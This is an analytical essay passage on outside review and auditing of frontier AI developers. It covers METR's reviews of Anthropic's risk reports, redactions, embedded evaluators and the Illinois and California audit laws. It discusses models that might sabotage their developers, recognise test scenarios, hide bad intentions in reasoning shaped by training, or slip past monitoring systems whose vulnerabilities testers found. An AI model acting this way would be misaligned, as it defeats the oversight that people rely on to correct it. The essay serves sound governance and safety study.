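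Commercial secrets are a particular problem for Cotra's first benefit. Competitors would learn most from how a company trains and monitors its models, which is also among the information it has most reason to protect. A company can partly solve this by showing outside reviewers the unredacted material and letting them publish their conclusions. When the nonprofit METR reviewed part of the August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, and Cotra wants to keep that kind of trust to a minimum.

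## Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk several times since October 2025. There was no agreed limit on catastrophic risk for METR to apply, so it rated the quality of the arguments on scales it had devised itself. If the argument in the first section is right, these reviews should have produced only METR's opinion or cover for Anthropic.

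### METR's scales

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main claims about Opus 4 were that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

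For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers rated 16 claims in three ways:

- Adequacy of information: does Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or could a little more information easily clear up an ambiguity?
- Analytical rigor: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic as confident as it should be?
- Agreement: does METR believe the claim, given the report and any other evidence?

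They also graded each problem by its effect on Anthropic's conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue raised real doubt about a claim, but the conclusion still held. A critical issue was likely to affect the conclusion.

A reviewer can use these scales without knowing how much risk is acceptable, because the benchmark is the developer's own claim, as in the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. But the scales are not settled criteria, since two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a gap in the evidence is minor or significant. Anthropic also didn't put a number on "very low", so METR could agree with the phrase while having a different probability in mind.

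An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version, completed after Anthropic had revised its report and answered questions, listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of these 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed.

METR's most valuable contribution probably came from a checklist of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not directly shaped the model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which are harder to detect if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic first replied that any training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

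METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it finished. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal review by one of its own teams, and other private material. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic check METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that the check was meant to stop leaks, and Anthropic made no changes. METR also assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public report and found the redactions reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the missing evidence.

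METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It also warned that its methods at the time would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

### The same conclusion with weaker support

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar case for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind 8 of the 15 claims it rated, up from 3 of 16 in October.

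METR had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic had relied on artificial test scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. The second objection was that Anthropic had little convincing evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic depended mainly on a small survey of employees and made few predictions that later experience could prove wrong.

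METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Some answers reassured METR, which downgraded one issue from significant to minor. In another answer, Anthropic said that one of its experiments had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This left METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

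METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. METR suggested a different label for only one redaction, which Anthropic had made for "public safety reasons". It wanted the label to mention operational security as well. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version.

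METR acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful, but it arrives too late to help decide whether to release the model.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was harsher. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the claim but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

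Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish employees who put the chance at 40% from those who put it at 1%.

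Five employees first gave a different answer, so Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something else. METR still rated the miscount a significant issue. It wrote that an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

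METR had other objections to the survey:

- Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction.
- A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a sceptical answer.
- In METR's earlier experiments with software developers, people had been poor judges of how much AI affected their own work.

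Even a perfect survey would not have been enough, because AI could speed up AI research enormously without replacing the researchers. For instance, if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress might become dangerously fast.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research on its own in the important fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any of those fields. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone.

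This exposes a weakness in METR's scales. METR reserves the "critical" grade for a flaw that makes it disagree with the conclusion. Since it already believed the conclusion for other reasons, no flaw in Anthropic's argument could earn that grade. The ratings therefore make the May review look about as severe as the one in March:

| METR's review | Claims rated | Claims with significant problems in the reasoning | Did METR agree that the risk was low? |
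|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 16 | 3 | Yes |
| March 2026 | 15 | 8 | Yes |
| May 2026 | 5 | 3 | Yes, but the report did not establish it |

Anthropic gave METR a private supplement with the survey questions and other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the review and to veto its publication, but did neither. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. METR said it wanted companies in future reviews to have only the right to redact. It also published a second version of the review, which assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey.

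### The factor of two

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments.

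The other review, published on November 5, was part of a much larger project. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and Anthropic's own use of AI.

METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had set that threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In August it had said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

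Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor was above two. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

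An estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and the uncertainty is far larger than that. Suppose its standard error is 0.33, about what METR's confidence interval for a related measure implies, and that errors follow a normal distribution. If we knew nothing else, the chance that the true factor is above 2 would be

1 − Φ((2 − 1.97) ÷ 0.33) ≈ 46%,

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high. If we lower the best guess to 1.85 for that reason, the chance is still about a third. Anthropic's public statement could therefore have been its honest best guess and still have left out what readers most needed to know. People generally want an early warning to sound before they are sure of the danger, so a one-in-three chance may be reason enough to act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

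METR's own estimates for October varied a good deal:

| Measure | Pace of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

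The answer depends partly on the period used for comparison. If Anthropic made unusually slow progress before late 2025, its later progress looks like a bigger acceleration than it was. That might help explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. It might also fall because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

The threshold also requires that AI plausibly explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier rate. AI would then have made progress 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. On these rough figures, Anthropic's progress is fast enough to meet its July policy's comparison with the earlier rate, but not the policy's comparison with the rate expected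 without much help from AI.

Ajeya Cotra read the evidence differently and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold. She published this view in her own name in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

She also explained how a doubling of the pace of progress could fit with a much larger effect on individual researchers. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means a yearly gain of 81 times instead of nine. If computing power still contributes only its usual factor of three, better algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Developing better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where the two matter equally, tripling the pace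 of algorithmic progress without more computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much work. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster.

A company whose researchers are nine times as productive may only just have doubled its progress, so "Research is not yet twice as fast" could mean very different things depending on whether it refers to the researchers or to the models they produce.

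In the same week that METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It later announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. We can't tell how much METR's review influenced that decision.

The number helped METR. In May, METR could only object that a survey was poor evidence, but in November it could use the number to show that Anthropic's wording hid how close the company was to its own limit. But METR and Anthropic still had to decide how to measure progress, which earlier period to compare it with, and how much doubt to tolerate.

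### The evidence readers could not see

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material included estimates of how fast algorithms were improving and details of what might slow further progress.

This was a change from October 2025, when METR found the redactions small and reasonable. Anthropic said it made the new redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa notes that METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

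The reason is somewhat persuasive even for readers who care only about safety, because details that help competitors speed up could worsen the problem under review. But those details are also trade secrets, so a company with only commercial motives could give the same explanation.

Anthropic also had some control over the scope of the assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR staff did not test the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to.

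Zvi Mowshowitz thought the result justified the trade-offs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, said he would have liked fewer redactions, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report. METR can publish only on the terms it negotiates, but Congress can compel disclosure, as it did in 1957 when it made the reactor safety committee's reports public by law.

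### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess finished models and the training process. He immediately committed Anthropic to this and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

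Anthropic set out its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, 2026. It gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic could not veto what they published, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), an article on a French technology site. But it kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The lack of a veto makes the evaluators more independent, though a company with broad redaction rights can still withhold most of the evidence.

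Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. A firm as large as Accenture won't depend on one contract, but it may still want to keep Anthropic as a client.

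Apollo Research welcomed the idea in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would address the biggest weakness of METR's scales, which is that they depend heavily on the judgement of whoever applies them.

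When METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5, it gave the company a checklist similar to Anthropic's. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents working inside the company. They found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

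That exercise had a clearer benchmark than the reviews of Anthropic's reports. A monitoring system is supposed to notice certain behaviour, and testers can check whether it does. They can show that the system misses some of that behaviour without knowing how likely a catastrophe is or what likelihood would be acceptable. But they can't determine from the test whether the repaired system is good enough.

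In November OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors. Having several assessors could make it easier to see when one is too lenient, provided they examine the same things and can publish their disagreements.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, the same month that Amodei made his pledge. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, made three main objections:

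- METR is not independent enough. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.
- It has too few staff.
- It has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away.

Gyges found the proposal so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

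The strongest objection is that outside reviewers lack authority. A bank supervisor can impose penalties and the bank can't remove it, whereas METR works at Anthropic only with the company's permission. METR acknowledged in November that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out the supervisor's legal powers. But those powers weren't enough at JPMorgan or Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners failed to use them in time.

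METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the November assessment, while the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. The smaller team still seems to have made better use of what it saw. METR had a narrower question to answer than the OCC, which had to supervise an entire bank.

The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also says that several AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. An audit firm with such ties would have trouble persuading a regulator that it was independent. Yet METR also criticized Anthropic publicly, which a reviewer that only wanted to please the company would not have done. It said in May that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion,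 and in November that the company had withheld most of the best evidence.

Anthropic gave up its veto after Gyges wrote, which answers a small part of the case. The rest stands if "check" means someone who can stop the company, because METR can't. METR can tell outsiders that an argument is weak, which is useful as long as they don't mistake this for regulation. Readers could make that mistake after seeing Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which introduced METR simply as "an independent monitoring group".

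### What changed because of the reviews

METR's review exposed two errors that insiders at Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had wrongly described its own training and discovered the mistake only because METR asked for details. In May, METR found the company counting a missing answer as a no. METR could find both errors without a risk limit because it had access to the evidence and asked follow-up questions.

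The reviews clearly changed Anthropic's reports, but it is harder to show that they changed how the company treated its models. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning, and the company suggested steps in that direction for future models. None of the reviews is known to have delayed or stopped a release, and most came too late to do so. METR published its criticisms of the evidence on Opus 4.6 after the model was in public use, and its November verdict concerned models that Anthropic had in July. Evaluators working inside the company could learn of problems sooner, but Anthropic would still decide what to do about them.

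METR has shown that it can reach an adverse conclusion about an argument, but it has not yet concluded that a model's risk was too high, perhaps because the risk was low. If it ever does, the lack of a limit will matter more, because Anthropic could accept every fact in the review and reply that it considers the risk worth taking.

Outsiders learned a great deal from the earlier reviews. Anyone could read about the survey's missing answer and judge how much it mattered. In November, outsiders learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which the company had not told them in August. But they had to take much of the case for that conclusion on trust.

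## The Illinois law requiring audits of AI developers

METR can review Anthropic only with Anthropic's permission. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The auditor will have a legal right to see unredacted documents, but no set limit on risk to judge the developer against. It will mostly check whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

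### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Because the computing threshold measures the amount of training rather than what the model can do, an equally capable model trained below that threshold would fall outside the framework.

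The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could bring in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules, and the reports there were badly misleading. The Illinois Act also doesn't require developers to change auditors, though Gujarat made plants do so after three years.

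The auditor's signed report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements on frameworks and reporting
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the developer could comply better
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority
- the audit's method, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

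Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions and can remove trade secrets, for example, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as secrecy allows. The Act gives state officials a clear right only to the redacted report. It also exempts unredacted copies from public records requests, which provides for the possibility that officials obtain one.

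Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the audit and framework rules, such as by skipping the audit or failing to comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The emergency management agency can impose smaller penalties itself, such as $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly disclosure statement about the company's owners and contacts. The Act gives investors and injured people no right to sue, and it sets no penalty for a careless auditor. The Securities Act of 1933, by contrast, let investors sue the accountant.

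### A benchmark that the developer writes

The Act itself sets some of the duties the auditor checks. The developer must publish a framework, review it every year, release a report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The developer's framework sets the rest, because the Act requires the developer to comply with whatever it wrote there.

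The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and protection against theft. The Act sets no minimum for any of them. The developer can also change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The framework therefore gives an auditor a criterion, but not a settled one, because the developer can change it alone. Anthropic revised its thresholds three times in five months of 2026, and an auditor covering that period would have had to determine which version applied on each day.

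Consider two developers that each release four models in a year:

| | Strict developer | Vague developer |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the framework | 12 named tests before every release | "Appropriate" testing before every release |
| Tests promised | 48 | No number |
| Tests run | 46 | 10 |
| Likely finding | Two deviations, possibly material | No deviation |

The strict developer ran more than four times as many tests, yet only its audit is likely to report a problem. The Act doesn't define "substantial compliance", so the auditor decides whether 46 tests out of 48 is enough. An auditor might accept 96%, or might object because both missing tests were about biological weapons. Even a favourable finding might not protect the company, because the penalty clause applies to a failure to comply with the framework and doesn't include the word "substantially".

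The audit requirement gives developers a reason to promise less. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on such audits, warns that the reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping its promises, but also by making fewer of them.

Vague promises are already common. *Show Your Work* (2026), an article by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights that supports the law, cites a statement that a company "may also solicit external expert input" and concludes that nobody can meaningfully audit such commitments.

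Developers face some limits on how vague they can be. A framework without any thresholds would arguably break the Act, which requires developers to describe how they define them. Journalists and customers can also compare the published frameworks. But an auditor who thinks a framework is too weak has no duty to report that, because the recommendations the Act requires are about compliance.

### Skipped tests and broken controls

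An audit can be useful even when a company's promises are modest. Companies skip things they have promised, especially when hurrying to release a product, and an auditor can check their records against the framework. If a company promised that a safety officer would approve every release, the auditor may find an approval dated the day after the launch. If it promised that only 20 people could copy the model, the access records may list 60.

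Ordinary sampling works well for this kind of check. Suppose a framework requires a second person to approve every transfer of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it. If staff skip the approval 5% of the time, an auditor who examines 60 randomly chosen transfers will find at least one violation with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Auditors can't do this with catastrophes, which are too rare to sample.

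A control can also work as described and fail at its purpose. For example, a monitoring system may run every day, as promised, and miss most of what it is supposed to detect. The auditor could test for that failure and report it if the developer had promised in its framework to detect 90% of a certain kind of misbehaviour, but might have nothing to report if the developer had promised only to monitor.

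Cooley expects AI audits to require companies to show that their safeguards actually reduce risk. The NYU Stern Center reads the Illinois audit more narrowly, as a check on compliance and not on whether the safeguards are adequate. The law's text mostly supports the narrower reading. For example, a developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release, but an auditor can confirm that the review took place without agreeing with its result.

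But the audit covers more than the framework. It covers a whole section of the Act that also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The developer cannot rewrite this rule. If the Act had applied in 2026, an auditor with access to the underlying documents might have had to consider two of Anthropic's statements that METR questioned, about the speed of its research and the result of its staff survey. The auditor might have found both honest and reasonable.

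The required audit doesn't directly cover developers' duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section of the law. The auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own plan for identifying and handling incidents.

### "A profession that does not exist"

It is unclear who will do the audits. In a July column for the Chicago Tribune, reprinted in The Korea Times as *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski wrote that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". Illinois has no licence or register for AI auditors and no board to discipline bad ones. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company and would gain from a new profession, but they are right that the Act leaves these out.

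The Malackowskis think accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls and can hire AI experts, but have not yet combined the two in an established method. Specialised AI evaluators have the technical knowledge, but they test models rather than certify compliance. The Malackowskis add that many evaluators have research relationships with the developers, which they say the Act forbids. The Act actually forbids a financial interest. The evaluator METR has accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as one.

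The reference to generally accepted auditing standards is of limited help. In American accounting, the phrase means the rules for auditing financial statements, and separate attestation standards apply to other subjects. Both sets of standards cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and remain independent, but not which tests a developer should run on a model or which results should worry people.

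Like the international standard described in the first section, the American attestation standards require accountants to use criteria that different practitioners would apply consistently. An accountant who took this seriously might refuse to give a clean conclusion on a promise of "appropriate" testing. Evaluators who are not accountants have no such professional rule, so a developer that makes vague promises would have a reason to hire one of them instead.

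According to the Malackowskis, a technology arrives, someone finds a way to measure it, and a profession forms around the measurement, in a historical sequence that "never varies." They mention the Chicago laboratory that began testing electrical products in 1894, the grading of grain at the Chicago Board of Trade, and the securities laws of the 1930s. The securities laws fit this sequence badly, because Congress required company audits decades before accountants had settled rules.

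### The supporters' replies

Before the bill passed, NetChoice and other technology trade groups argued that mandatory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. This is close to the argument in the first section.

The NYU Stern Center replies that developers, regulators and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, almost 18 months from the signing, and that the law itself will push people to develop the missing expertise and methods. It also argues that the audit is modest, so audits can begin before people agree on how to measure safety.

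The history of accounting supports the idea that compulsory audits produce standards, but 18 months looks short. After the Securities Act of 1933, the profession took six years to accept that auditors should normally check a client's inventory. The SEC also pushed accountants towards common rules. The Illinois Act gives no agency a comparable role, although the NYU Stern Center suggests that the emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

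The reply about modesty is correct, but a developer that has "substantially complied" may still have a dangerous model and a framework that permits it. The NYU Stern Center accepts that more is needed and wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks.

The law could also change before anyone tries it out. *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reported that technology lobbyists planned to seek changes. According to the NYU Stern Center, New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its own AI law after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill.

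### Registers and approved verifiers

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 into law on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering. The text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), contains several safeguards that the Illinois Act lacks:

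- Auditors may not audit systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run.
- An auditor may not discuss a job with the client during the audit, or assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject at the client within the past year.
- The report must disclose material gaps in the evidence or access that the auditor had.
- The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register.

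To register, an auditor provides information and pays a fee but does not take an examination. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so the legislature evidently expected that such standards might not be available. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's rules, including its attestation standards.

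SB 813 concerns a more select group of auditors. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risk. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. This arrangement falls far short of the standing standards board that Manheim and colleagues want, but the working groups could produce some of the same material.

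Earlier versions were more ambitious. In one, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). That would have given companies a strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the approved bodies (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813*). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't decide the case.

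*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 1 hearing, still refers in its title to a state commission on AI standards, but the legislature removed the commission before passing the bill. A version with the commission would have had the state develop standards for assessing AI models. The signed law mainly covers how the state selects and supervises the assessors.

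Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would create its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to investigate and recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, hopes legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

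### How far to trust an audit

A register can show who did an audit but not how thorough it was. Two auditors could both report substantial compliance even if one interviewed a developer's staff for a week and the other spent months examining its internal systems.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to show this difference, but the levels don't help anyone decide how much risk is acceptable. If the vague developer were audited at level 4, the highest level, the audit would establish very reliably that it had done "appropriate" testing. A level 1 audit of a company with a strict risk limit could leave real doubt about whether the company had stayed within that limit.

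Readers of an Illinois audit could estimate its level themselves, because the auditor must describe the method and the kinds of information reviewed. But the Act lets developers forbid note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on the premises. Although there are sound security reasons for these restrictions, they would make it hard for a second auditor to retrace the work, or for the first to defend it later.

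### The dispute in Congress

Federal law may supersede state laws on AI. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers. When Newsom signed the California bills, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Xinhua. The Illinois Act lets developers comply with federal rules instead, if those rules include independent audits and incident reporting at least as strict as the state's.

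Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of AI developers. By early December 2026, members had made three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models, according to the publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

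Anthropic had circulated a milder bill, which Politico published in October. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to revise that wording.

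A licence would let the government exclude incompetent or compromised evaluators. But without agreed methods, the licensing body would have to judge applicants mostly by their credentials, which could favour large accounting firms over small technical groups such as METR.

The dispute over blocking models is largely about who has the burden of proof. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission first, as aircraft manufacturers do. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to prove the danger, which would be hard because nobody can currently measure the risk well. The reactor committee could not have met such a test in 1956. It objected to Fermi 1 because there was too little evidence to be sure the reactor was safe, and did not claim that an accident was imminent.

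### How the audits might do on the four tests

No developer has yet had to undergo an Illinois audit, so the four tests can only give predictions.

Auditors will probably find some skipped tests and broken controls that senior managers did not know about. They are less likely to find that a developer has misjudged what its model can do, because a company can follow its framework and still be wrong about the risk. If auditors chosen by developers behave like those in Gujarat, they will report less than they see. Publication may reduce this problem, since Gujarat's auditors reported only to the plant and the regulator.

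Developers will probably change their conduct before the first audit. Levi and colleagues suggest a voluntary trial audit to find and fix problems early. Some companies will then change their practices to match their frameworks, while others will weaken the frameworks instead. One could see which is more common by comparing how many commitments name a test, a number or a date in the frameworks published in 2026 and in those in force in January 2028. A large drop would suggest that the law had weakened the frameworks its audits rely on.

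An auditor can report that a developer has not substantially complied. Such reports will probably be rare, because the developer chooses the auditor and writes the framework. The developer might have to pay a fine, but the Act wouldn't stop it from releasing the model.

Outsiders will probably learn more under the Illinois law than they do now, especially about developers that currently allow little outside review. Developers will have less room than New York's employers to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, because it sets numerical thresholds for revenue and computing power. They could still redact heavily, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment, and the attorney general would then have no clear right to see more than the public does.
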